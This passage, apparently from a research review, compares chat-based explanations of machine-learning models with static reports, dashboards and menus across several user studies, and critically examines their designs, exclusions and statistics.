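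One group clicked on questions in a list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group received a report with all the answers, in the same order as the list. Nobody typed anything, so the system could not misinterpret a question.

| Question | Method behind the answer |
|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most, which matter least, and how strong is each? (three questions) | LIME |
| What would have to be different to switch the prediction? | A search for several counterfactuals |
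| How much could change without switching the prediction? | An anchor rule |
| What happens if only this attribute changes? | New predictions with all other attributes held fixed |
| How are the values of this attribute distributed? | Statistics of the dataset |

The experiment had three phases. In the initial test, participants judged a set of people without seeing any predictions or explanations, which measured how well they did by intuition alone. In the learning phase, they guessed a person's income, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of that person. In the final test, they predicted the model's output for each person from the initial test, without explanations.

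Mindlin and colleagues excluded almost half of the recruits and analysed the remaining 107, of whom 53 had used the chat and 54 had read reports. The groups did not differ significantly in the initial test, but the chat group did better in the final test (Mann-Whitney U = 1,003, p = 0.004). This U value means that the report reader scored higher in about 1,003 of the 2,862 possible pairs of a chat user and a report reader, counting ties as half. A randomly chosen chat user therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

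The p-value seems to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With groups of this size, a two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is also significant.

Chat users did not think they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their answers. This is the reverse of the car insurance experiment, where satisfaction rose but test scores did not. A questionnaire alone would therefore have been misleading in both experiments.

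The groups also scored about the same on the altered cases during the learning phase, when everyone had just seen explanations of an almost identical person. Their scores differed only when they had to apply what they had learnt to the original cases without help. The researchers suggest that deciding what to ask made people think harder. The report may also have shown too much at once, in which case a shorter one might have worked as well as the chat. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The paper also does not give separate times for the two groups, so extra time could have played a part, as it may have in the admissions experiment.

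### Who dropped out of the analysis, and who learnt most

The exclusions make the result less certain. Routine rules required participants to finish the study, pass at least one attention check and not rush. The researchers had also added a random attribute called "Work Life Balance", which had no effect on the model's predictions. They excluded anyone who cited it as a reason for their choices in the final test, which is more of a problem.

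Someone who cites an irrelevant attribute may be inattentive, but may also have tried and failed to understand the model. The rule therefore removed some of the weakest learners based on what they did after the explanations. It could also have affected the groups differently, because every report stated that this attribute mattered least, while chat users saw this only if they asked. If the rule mainly removed chat users who had asked few questions, it made the chat look better than it was. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, but different kinds of people may have been removed from each. An analysis of everyone who finished would show whether the exclusions changed the result.

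The task was also easier than the researchers first intended. They piloted a diabetes model with only numerical inputs on 80 computer science students, who struggled to remember thresholds and apply them to new patients. So for the main experiment, the researchers used mostly categorical inputs, such as occupation, and made the test cases in the learning phase similar to those participants had just studied. The chat's advantage might not hold for a model with dozens of numerical inputs.

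Mindlin and colleagues then compared the fifteen chat users who had improved most with fifteen who had not improved. The best learners asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed. They typically began with the most important attributes and then examined them one by one, while the weakest learners more often went straight to single attributes. Yet both groups rated the answers about changing a single attribute the least useful.

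Participants chose how many questions to ask and in what order, so this doesn't show that either choice helped them learn about the model. Keener participants may ask more and also learn more. A further experiment could test whether the order matters by suggesting one to some users and letting others choose their own.

### Finding an answer with a chat or a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel, a chat system, with an explanation dashboard that was also interactive. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with at least graduate-level knowledge of it. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and five similar ones using the dashboard, in random order. The questions included whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction and how many people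 with diabetes the model had failed to identify. Participants could also answer that they were unable to tell.

| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, chat | Machine-learning group, dashboard | Machine-learning group, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

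The last row is the product of the other two. By that measure, the chat raised the share of questions that health workers answered correctly by 30 percentage points. It was also faster, with a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159. Among health workers, 82% found the chat easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. The machine-learning group also found it easier, but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it. One member of that group preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion rather than receive an answer within seconds.

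Much of the difficulty with the dashboard was in navigating it. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with it came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, switch to explanations for single cases, find the patient and rank the features, whereas with the chat they could just ask. A dashboard that opened on the right patient might have narrowed the gap. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared another chat assistant with an open-source dashboard of this kind, but its analysis included only five of the ten participants, too few for a reliable comparison.

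As in the admissions experiment, participants had the tool open while they answered, so the scores measure how well they could find facts about the model, not what they remembered. A nurse can ask which feature mattered most for patient 49 and copy the answer correctly without knowing how the model would treat patient 50. Mindlin and colleagues tested for that knowledge by taking the explanations away and asking for predictions. They did this within the same session, so their result doesn't show whether the knowledge would last until the following week.

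Whether this matters depends on how people will use the tool. An auditor who needs to know how often a model misses a disease can look it up each time, so they need a fast and accurate chat. A nurse who must notice when a prediction looks odd needs some idea of what the model normally does, because otherwise they wouldn't know to ask.

### The same explanations with a better listener

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues published their SimXAI experiment in October 2026. They kept TalkToModel's diabetes data, model and explanation methods, and replaced only the part that interprets questions and writes the replies. The replacement was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Thirty people without specialist knowledge used both versions in random order, answering nine questions with each.

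| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Turns in the chat | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes in the chat | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

Participants preferred the new version by 80% to 17%. Both versions had the same explanations available, so the difference came from how well the chat understood questions and phrased its answers. The experiment had no group that received static explanations, so it does not show whether either chat is better than a written report. Like the original TalkToModel study, it measured whether people could find answers during the chat, not what they remembered afterward.

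The 59% is well below the 79% of all questions that health workers answered correctly with TalkToModel in the earlier study. The two studies had different participants and different questions. In the earlier study, the researchers chose questions that were straightforward to answer with either tool, and TalkToModel could not interpret only six of more than a thousand messages. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues deliberately included questions that required several turns, where the user refers back to something said before. TalkToModel's fixed commands often handled these badly. In one example, TalkToModel misidentified what "it" referred to and gave the wrong information.

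Results from older chat systems may therefore understate what conversation can do. The outcome of comparing a chat system with a dashboard also depends heavily on which chat system and which questions the researchers choose.

### Planning a family's afternoon

A better grasp of language does not guarantee better results on the user's task. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a planning program that schedules activities but cannot fit them all in, and that explains which goals conflict. Suppose a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. These two goals form a minimal conflict, which means that they can't both happen, but either could happen without the other. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system identifies the type of question and the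 goal, looks up the conflicts, and replies that the parent would have to give up the match.

Participants had fifteen minutes to choose among nineteen activities for a parent and two children. Each activity was worth one to three points, and the best possible plan scored 27. Participants earned a larger bonus for a higher score. The problem contained 224 minimal conflicts, too many to work through by hand. The program had no access to the points, so it could explain which activities clashed but could not recommend which to drop.

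Fouilhé and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to one of two interfaces. In one, 65 people picked questions from a fixed menu and read templated answers. In the other, 66 people typed freely or clicked on suggested questions, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, interpreted the questions and worded the answers. Both interfaces gave access to the same conflict calculations, and neither was static.

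| | Menu and templates | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Minutes spent | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores were nearly the same. They varied enough within each group that the chat could have lowered the average by about one point or raised it by nearly two. But chat users rated their interface significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task less difficult.

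Chat users also needed only half as many questions, partly because one question could trigger many checks. For example, a user could ask whether any other activity would fit, and the system would check each remaining one in turn. On average, a chat user's eleven questions triggered about 42 checks. Chat did not save time overall, but most participants used nearly all of the fifteen minutes, which left little room for a difference.

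Among chat users, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the menu group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they use it fully. But as with the best learners in the income experiment, more motivated people may simply have both asked more and planned better.

The analysis left out anyone who never used the explanations, so it doesn't show what would happen if people were free to ignore them. It also covers only one planning problem, with the same activities and points for everyone. A problem with fewer or more complicated conflicts might favour either interface. The participants were not professional planners, who might ask questions that a fixed menu cannot handle.

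### More ways to ask about a hotel

Two experiments on hotel recommendations compared different degrees of interactivity. In the earlier one, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler asked 170 people to choose a hotel from a list of recommendations (*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, 2021). Everyone could click to see why the system recommended a hotel, and got a summary of how many guests had praised or criticised features such as its rooms and staff. Half could also open the guests' comments on a particular feature.

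The later experiment appeared first in a dissertation, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews* (Hernandez Bocanegra, 2022), and then in an article, *Explaining Recommendations through Conversations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2023). Its 162 participants used either a graphical interface with links or a chatbot to which they typed questions. In each group, only some participants could open the supporting comments. The chatbot sorted questions into types with BERT, a language model from 2018 that classifies text but does not write replies. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

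| Rating | 2021, fewer options | 2021, more options | 2023, fewer options | 2023, more options | 2023, graphical | 2023, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | 3.92 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 3.90 | 3.82 | 3.75 |
| Transparency | 4.02 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Helps to choose well | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.98 | 3.88 | 3.91 |
| Trust | 3.86 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 3.91 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

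More options led to higher ratings of explanation quality and trust in both experiments. The effect on transparency was significant only in the later experiment, and the effect on how well the system helped people choose was significant only in the earlier one. Whether people clicked or typed made no significant difference to any rating.

The gains are small, and it is unclear what caused them. Only people with more options could read the comments, so the benefit may have come from the content rather than the interaction. In the 2021 experiment, only 48% of those with the extra options used any of them. Either the options considerably helped the people who used them, or merely seeing the options made a good impression. Neither experiment tested understanding, and no choice of hotel was right or wrong, so the ratings can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

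Chatbot users could miss a serious complaint about a feature they hadn't thought to ask about, a drawback that the averages don't show. The chatbot answered the question asked and summarised opinions on no more than two features, whereas the graphical interface listed up to ten in one table, starting with those the user cared about most. When describing how the system worked, chatbot users were also less likely to mention that it took their preferences into account. The table had shown this to everyone, but the chatbot explained it only in reply to general questions, which were about 12% of those asked.

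To build the chatbot, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler had collected 1,806 typed questions about recommended hotels. Only 24 of them concerned the system, its algorithm or its data. Most people asked about the hotels, such as whether one had a pool, how good the food was, or which had the best service. A chatbot can answer such questions from guests' comments but not from feature attributions. If loan officers behave the same way, many of their questions to a chatbot will be about the applicant rather than the model.

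### When another answer does not correct a mistake

All these systems rely on users to ask the right question, but people who have misread an explanation may not realise they need to ask anything. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants examined three explanations one at a time: feature attributions, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score would change with one input. They mostly understood what each explanation showed, but when asked for something it did not contain, they often worked out an answer from their own assumptions. For example, some took the shape of a curve as a measure of the input's importance.

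The participants then got access to all the explanations, through a dashboard and through a chat in which a language model matched their questions to explanation methods. Neither reliably corrected the misreadings, probably because such a system answers the next question but cannot detect that the user drew a false conclusion from the last answer. Someone who believes that a curve shows importance has no reason to ask for the feature attributions that would show otherwise.

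Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the chat so that it checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chat explains why the user's inference doesn't follow, then offers an explanation that does answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising what they could not learn from feature attributions and curves.

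## Follow-up conversation about an explanation already given

The chat that Xuan and colleagues built starts with an explanation already on the screen. In two earlier experiments from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, everyone also studies a static explanation first, and then some participants discuss it. This design tests whether adding a conversation to an existing explanation is worthwhile. But people who discuss an explanation also spend longer looking at it and take the test a second time, so their scores might rise even if they learned nothing from the conversation. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison group that gets the extra time and the second test without the conversation.

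### Choosing the best of three image classifiers

For *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), Zhang, Yang and Li recruited 120 university students and staff who had not been involved in research on explainable AI. Most came from outside engineering.

In the test, three neural networks gave the same label to a photograph, such as "Siamese cat". Each label came with an explanation that marked the parts of the picture that had most influenced the network. Participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new photographs. Since the labels were identical, they could judge only from the explanations. In the cat example, the best network had used both the head and the body, while one of the others had partly used the background. The networks' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Participants answered five such questions, and guessing would get a third of them right on average.

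Each participant saw explanations from one of two methods. LIME outlined the important regions of the photograph. Grad-CAM, which uses signals from inside the network, overlaid a heatmap on the photograph, with the most important regions in red.

After the first test, half of the participants typed questions about one further example to what they believed was an AI system. A human expert in machine learning wrote the replies (a Wizard-of-Oz design), because Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure the benefit of such conversations before anyone built a chatbot. The other half read the same page for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then repeated the test and a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows average results before and after.

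| | LIME, conversation | LIME, reading | Grad-CAM, conversation | Grad-CAM, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best network | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 5.09 → 5.92 | 5.67 → 5.33 | 5.49 → 6.12 | 5.58 → 5.46 |
| Ease of use | 4.48 → 5.28 | 4.87 → 4.48 | 4.71 → 5.58 | 4.36 → 4.70 |
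| Intention to use | 5.25 → 5.83 | 5.73 → 5.27 | 5.52 → 6.08 | 5.45 → 5.33 |
| Trust | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Zhang and colleagues treat usefulness, ease of use and intention to use as three parts of acceptance. They report that every measure improved significantly more with conversation than with reading. For both methods, the gain in correct choices was 12 percentage points larger with conversation, or about 0.6 of a question out of five.

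People's sense of understanding was a poor indicator of their scores. After the conversation, LIME users felt they understood the explanations almost as well as Grad-CAM users did, but they chose the best network only 53% of the time, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM users. Before the conversation, Grad-CAM users rated their understanding near the middle of the scale but already chose correctly 82% of the time. They could apparently see which heatmap looked sensible without knowing how Grad-CAM worked.

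The researchers had selected pictures for which the better network also had the more sensible explanation. Participants could therefore make the right choice by applying the rule of thumb that a good network uses several distinctive parts of the animal and ignores the background. An expert who passed on this rule would have raised scores even if participants still did not know how LIME produced its outlines.

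The selection also affects what the trust ratings can show. Participants rated their trust in the explanation method, and such methods don't always reflect what a network is doing. Participants never saw an explanation that would have misled them, so trusting the method more could not lower their scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether the trust was misplaced.

### Was it the conversation or the extra time?

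Extra time and a second attempt at the test explain little of the improvement in scores. The reading group had both, and its scores rose by three points with LIME and fell by two with Grad-CAM.

But the reading group spent its 15 minutes on a page with one photograph, one explanation and some short descriptions, and participants couldn't continue until the timer ran out. Many had probably finished reading long before. Boredom or frustration may have lowered some of their ratings, which would make conversation look better by comparison. With LIME, for example, usefulness ratings rose by 0.83 points after conversation and fell by 0.34 after reading, so the reading group's decline accounts for more than a quarter of the gap. That group had also started with higher ratings, so some of its decline may be a drift back towards the average.

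The conversations also contained information that was not on the page. They averaged 27 turns of about 14 words each, or a little under 400 words in total, including the participants' questions. That much text could fit on a page that answered the most common questions. The experiment did not include such a page, so it shows that talking to an expert is better than rereading an explanation, but not that it is better than reading a fuller one.

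There is some reason to doubt that a chat helps people more than written answers do. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people the same dashboard with either a language-model chat or a fixed set of written answers (*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*). They found no significant difference in the groups' understanding, accuracy or ability to spot the model's errors. The experiment was small, but its design comes closer to giving both groups the same content than a reading timer does.

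### What people asked the expert

Only 16 of the participants' 397 questions were about how to read the diagram. The rest show how much background the static explanation left out.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Basic ideas about explanation methods | 95 |
| How the explanation methods work | 91 |
| Basic ideas in machine learning | 85 |
| Uses, accuracy and limits of the classifiers | 68 |
| Other explanations or other cases | 42 |
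| Reading the diagram | 16 |

Several people thought a heatmap showed the temperature of the animal. One asked, "if these are pictures, how do they figure out the heat", and another asked whether the system needed a heat sensor. Others confused LIME with the classifier it was explaining. One participant asked for an explanation of "perturbations of images" suitable for a five-year-old.

Zhang and colleagues write that they often could not have predicted these questions. Experts tend to forget what it is like not to know their subject, so they leave out things that seem obvious to them. One extra sentence on the page would fix the confusion over heat, but only once a designer knows about it. In a conversation, the expert could see the false assumption behind a question and correct it, instead of only answering the question as asked. The expert could also choose simpler words for someone who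 was struggling.

This worked because the participants' questions revealed their misreadings. Even a human expert might miss a misreading that never prompts a question, like some of those in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues. The expert in the Singapore experiment also both corrected misreadings and supplied background knowledge, so we can't tell how much each helped.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that whether an explanation works depends partly on the conversation's timing, its tone and the repair of misunderstandings. They build their call for research around three illustrative scenarios and report no experiments or measurements.

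### A trained model in the expert's place

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the human expert with a model called EMCEE. The sixty conversations from the earlier experiment were too few to train a model on, so they started with LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023 that processes pictures and text, and used it to generate its own training data.

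1. LLaVA-1.5 writes 2,000 imaginary conversations about static explanations. To make them more varied, the program divides each candidate word's score by 1.2, or by 2.3 if that round's conversations already contain the word, before turning the scores into probabilities.
2. A separate classifier looks for factual errors in the answers and deletes any exchange that seems to contain one. The team trained it on 1,500 statements about machine learning and explanation methods, half true and half false.
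3. The team trains LLaVA-1.5 further on the remaining exchanges, then repeats the process with the improved model, for five rounds in total.

The error detector correctly classified 79.5% of new statements, so some false answers stayed in the training material and some good ones were removed. Even so, when the researchers left the detector out, the finished model's replies shared less wording with the human experts' replies, and the drop was larger than when they left out either the variety step or the repeated rounds.

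Sixty people from a similar range of university subjects then took the same kind of test, with the same three networks. Twenty talked to EMCEE, twenty talked to LLaVA-1.5 without the extra training, and twenty read for 15 minutes. The researchers added two explanation methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by gradually changing a baseline image, such as a black one, into the photograph and adding up how strongly the prediction responds to that pixel along the way. Each person answered five questions before and five after, so each group made 100 choices each time. The ratings below are averages over the four methods.

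| | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices out of 100 | 45 → 47 | 46 → 54 | 46 → 67 |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |
| Usefulness | 5.17 → 5.03 | 5.17 → 5.45 | 5.12 → 5.85 |
| Trust | 4.05 → 4.08 | 4.14 → 4.44 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The three groups' scores changed by significantly different amounts (p = 0.007). Ease of use and intention to use followed the same pattern as usefulness, rising most for EMCEE and falling for reading.

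The LLaVA-1.5 group is especially useful for judging whether extra time explains the improvement. These participants also asked their own questions in a chat window and looked at the explanation again, yet they gained eight correct choices while the EMCEE group gained 21. If time, attention or the novelty of chatting had produced the whole gain, the two groups should have improved about equally. The quality of the answers is a more likely reason for the difference. Three annotators rated thirty answers from each system and judged 83% of EMCEE's to be factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. For questions about the explanation on the screen, they found 83% of EMCEE's answers easy to understand, compared with 63% of LLaVA-1.5's.

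Chatting may still have made people feel better informed than they were. Users of LLaVA-1.5 rated their own understanding 0.80 points higher after chatting, well over half the rise with EMCEE, although their scores improved much less. Trust in the explanations also rose with both systems, even though at least one in six sampled answers was wrong. The test did not measure whether participants believed the wrong answers.

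The results for individual explanation methods are too uncertain to rely on, because only five people in each group used each method. Correct choices rose most with EMCEE and SHAP, from 12 to 20 out of 25, but one or two people could account for much of that increase.

EMCEE did about as well as the human expert on the two methods that both experiments covered. Scores rose by 16 points with LIME and 12 with Grad-CAM after talking to EMCEE, compared with 15 and 10 after talking to the expert. Only ten people used EMCEE with these methods, and no experiment has randomly assigned participants to EMCEE or the expert, so this comparison could have missed a real difference. But the results don't suggest that a machine has to do much worse than a person on this test. The language models of late 2026 are also far stronger than LLaVA-1.5, so its poor answers are weak evidence of how a current model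 would perform without special training.

### Telling a language model to check what people understand

Besides answering questions, a good human explainer asks what the other person already knows, checks whether an explanation has worked, and tries another way if it hasn't. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether written instructions could make a language model do the same. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a model from 2024.

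The experiment had no group that only read a static explanation. All participants talked to the language model, and none saw a fixed explanation first. The experiment can therefore show whether one way of instructing the model is better than another, but not whether conversation is better than reading. The topics were the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle and the formation of black holes, rather than the decisions of an AI system.

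The basic prompt gave the model little more than an instruction to act as an explainer. The detailed prompt included instructions to look for gaps in the user's knowledge, ask questions to check understanding and adapt its explanations. People could chat for up to 15 minutes. The researchers analysed data from 277 participants, who rated their own understanding before and after the chat. Participants answered factual and practical questions only afterwards, so that an earlier test would not influence what they learnt.

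| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 2.4 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| Factual statements judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Practical questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Rating of how well the model involved and adapted to the user (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Self-rated understanding rose by 1.3 points with either prompt. The study had no static group, so we can't tell how much of this people would have gained from a short article on the same topic. We can't tell from the test scores either. Participants agreed or disagreed with factual statements, so guessing would get half of them right, and we don't know how many they could have judged correctly before the chat.

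With the detailed prompt, the model asked more questions, gave shorter replies and got users to explain more themselves. Users sent an average of 9.3 messages instead of 8.2 and spent about a minute longer in the chat. They noticed the difference and rated the model higher for it, but they did not learn significantly more.

One reason may be that the model adapted unreliably. In 14 conversations with the detailed prompt, a user indicated that they hadn't understood something. The model's next explanations were about 14% to 15% simpler for black holes and sleep, but 38% more complex for Quarto, on a standard measure based on sentence length and long words. Scores on the factual test also varied more with the detailed prompt, with more people doing very well and more doing badly. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the approach helped some users and not others, perhaps depending on how motivated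 they were.

### Correcting known misreadings

Xuan and colleagues gave their chat more specific help, a written description of what each explanation can and cannot show, including the mistakes people had made in the interviews. Their online study also had the kind of static group that Fichtel and colleagues lacked. All participants saw either feature attributions or curves for two credit applicants. One group had no chat. The other two had to ask at least five questions about each applicant, one using the full chat and the other using a reduced version that only pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question.

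Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chat. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | No chat | Chat that points out limits | Chat that also adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, feature attributions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Correct, curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Minutes for the whole study | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

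Greater caution alone does not explain the higher scores after the chats, although someone who always chose "cannot tell" would score 60%. With feature attributions, people who used the full chat also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, scoring 80.4% compared with 67.6% without a chat. Choosing "cannot tell" more often across all questions would have lowered their score on those four.

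The people without a chat finished five to six minutes sooner, so the extra time chat users spent could explain part of their advantage. Time can't explain much of the difference between the two chats, which took almost equally long but led to scores 14.5 and 22.7 points apart. The better chat supplied more explanations, so its advantage may come from that content and not from the way the conversation worked.

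The team had also written the common misreadings into the system before testing people on much the same ones. The study therefore doesn't show whether the chat could respond, as a human expert can, to a confusion that nobody has listed, such as the belief that a heatmap measures body heat.

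## Interaction when both groups get the same information

In the study by Xuan and colleagues, users of the more effective chat asked about twelve questions each. Across both chats, the explanation on the screen could not answer 77.5% of questions, and the more effective chat showed a further explanation for about two thirds of such questions. A typical user of that chat therefore saw around six explanations that the other two groups did not see.

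Many comparisons of interactive and static explanations give one group extra content, so a higher test score may come from that content rather than from control over the explanation. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, raise this objection to much of the earlier work. It matters most for experiments that found a gain. Liu, Lai and Tan displayed the model's weights only in the interactive version, and people still made no better decisions with it.

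Researchers can give both groups the same information in two ways. They can make the same content available to everyone, as Mindlin and colleagues did in the income experiment, where chat users still learnt more than report readers. Or they can make sure everyone receives the same content, for instance by recording one person's session and showing it to another. The first design lets interactive users skip what they don't need, which may be one of the ways interaction helps. The second removes that freedom and tests only the effect of taking part.

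### Fixed, random and user-controlled counterfactuals

Kölmel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, Germany. About half studied computer science, but nearly all knew little or nothing about explainable AI. They had to work out how a random forest classified invented data points. Each point had five numbers, labelled A to E, and the model predicted a yes-or-no outcome, F. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. The letters had no meaning, so participants couldn't rely on existing beliefs about topics such as loans or insurance.

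Participants picked one of ten data points and clicked a button to get ten counterfactuals. A search program produced these by making random changes, keeping the best candidates and recombining them. Among candidates that flipped the prediction, it preferred those closest to the original point:

distance = sum over A to E of (weight × |new value − old value| ÷ range of the feature).

A runs from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20, so with equal weights a change of 10 in A adds as much distance as a change of 2 in B (0.1 each). If the weight on B doubles, the same change in B adds 0.2, and the search will tend to change A instead. A user can set the weights to explore whether the prediction would flip without a change in B.

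The three groups differed in who set the weights:

- Fixed: all weights stayed equal.
- Random: the program drew new weights for each request and excluded each feature with a probability of 15%.
- User-controlled: participants set the weights with sliders and could exclude features.

Everyone could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked for 30 minutes, so even the fixed group's explanation was not strictly static. On average, that group made about 31 selections from the ten data points, or roughly three per point, and generated about as many sets of counterfactuals.

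The test that followed was modelled on the one in the admissions experiment. Participants had to say which features influenced the outcome, predict the model's output for new points, and choose the change most likely to reverse a prediction. In the table, F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With this many participants, a value above about 3.15 is statistically significant.

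| | Fixed | Random | User-controlled | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | 0.23 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.40 |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | 3.33 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 10.89 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 15.25 |
| Seconds per data point | 65 | 114 | 52 | 8.60 |

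Control over the weights made the task more demanding and frustrating without improving people's understanding of the model. With about 21 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points on the test to a gain of about 0.6, compared with fixed weights. In the admissions experiment, adjustable profiles raised scores by 12% to 15% of the maximum. A gain of that size is unlikely here, though a smaller one could have gone undetected.

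The fixed group got less information than the other two groups, because only those two could see what would flip the prediction when, say, feature A had to stay the same. Having more information is unlikely to explain why they learnt no more than the fixed group. The comparison between random and user-controlled weights is better controlled, because both groups could get counterfactuals with any combination of weights. These two groups' scores also hardly differed.

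The groups did explore differently. Participants with sliders excluded a third of the features on average, and Kölmel and colleagues think they did so to make the task manageable. Those with random weights spent the longest on each data point, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern in settings that had none.

The researchers also suggest that people with less control overestimated how well they understood the model, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. The test scores give this little support, since the fixed group understood the model as well as the others did. The sliders may instead have given people more to understand. The questionnaire was about "the application's algorithm", which for slider users could include how the weights worked.

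Scores were fairly high in all three groups, so sliders may have had little room to raise them for a model with only five inputs. Participants also received no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment does not show how control would affect their decisions.

### Correcting a faulty bicycle forecast

In the experiment by Kruschel and colleagues, participants did have to make decisions, and they earned a larger bonus for more accurate ones. The model used the weather, season, time and type of day to forecast how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from the inputs, so a dashboard can show how it works as a set of curves.

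The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data. This raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130 and produced some implausible curves, such as higher demand in strong wind. Most people know that wind puts cyclists off, which is the kind of outside knowledge users need to spot a model's mistakes.

The 42 participants had jobs that involved business decisions. In a learning phase, they saw the model's forecast and its curves for sixteen cases, made their own forecasts, and then found out how far off they and the model had been. The model did well on eight of these cases and badly on the other eight. One group could question a chat assistant built on an OpenAI language model (version not reported). The other could open a list of written questions and answers, which covered common questions from a pretest and the topics the researchers had designed the chat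 to handle.

Participants then made forecasts for new cases without feedback or either form of help. Afterwards, they answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it went wrong.

| | Chat | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in bicycles | 100.73 | 97.87 | Model alone: 120.56 |
| Correct answers about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% | Guessing: 20% |
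| Correct answers about the model's errors | 34% | 31% | Guessing: 17% |

Participants' errors were on average about 21 bicycles smaller than the model's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment had no group without assistance, so the improvement may not have come from either the chat or the written answers. Participants may have needed only common sense about the weather and feedback on sixteen forecasts to do better than the model.

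None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues write that, because the observed effect is so small, they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. Their own figures don't justify this confidence. The chat group's error was 2.86 bicycles higher, with a t value of 0.46. Since t is the difference divided by its standard error, the standard error must be about 6.2. For groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.03 standard errors in each direction:

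2.86 ± 2.03 × 6.2 ≈ −10 to +15.

Compared with written answers, chat could therefore have reduced the average error by as much as 10 bicycles or increased it by as much as 15. A reduction of 10 would be almost half of the total improvement over the model, enough to matter to anyone choosing between chat and written answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, the researchers would have needed about 64 people in each group, roughly three times as many as they had. On the understanding test, a true gain of ten percentage points from chat would also fit the data, though rounding makes this calculation less exact.

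Participants also spent an average of 74 minutes on the study but made only modest use of the help available, so it had little chance to improve their forecasts. The chat offered slightly more information than the written list because, unlike the list, it could query the model to answer questions about a particular case. The researchers plan a larger study that includes a group with no assistance and varies the feedback and the curves separately.

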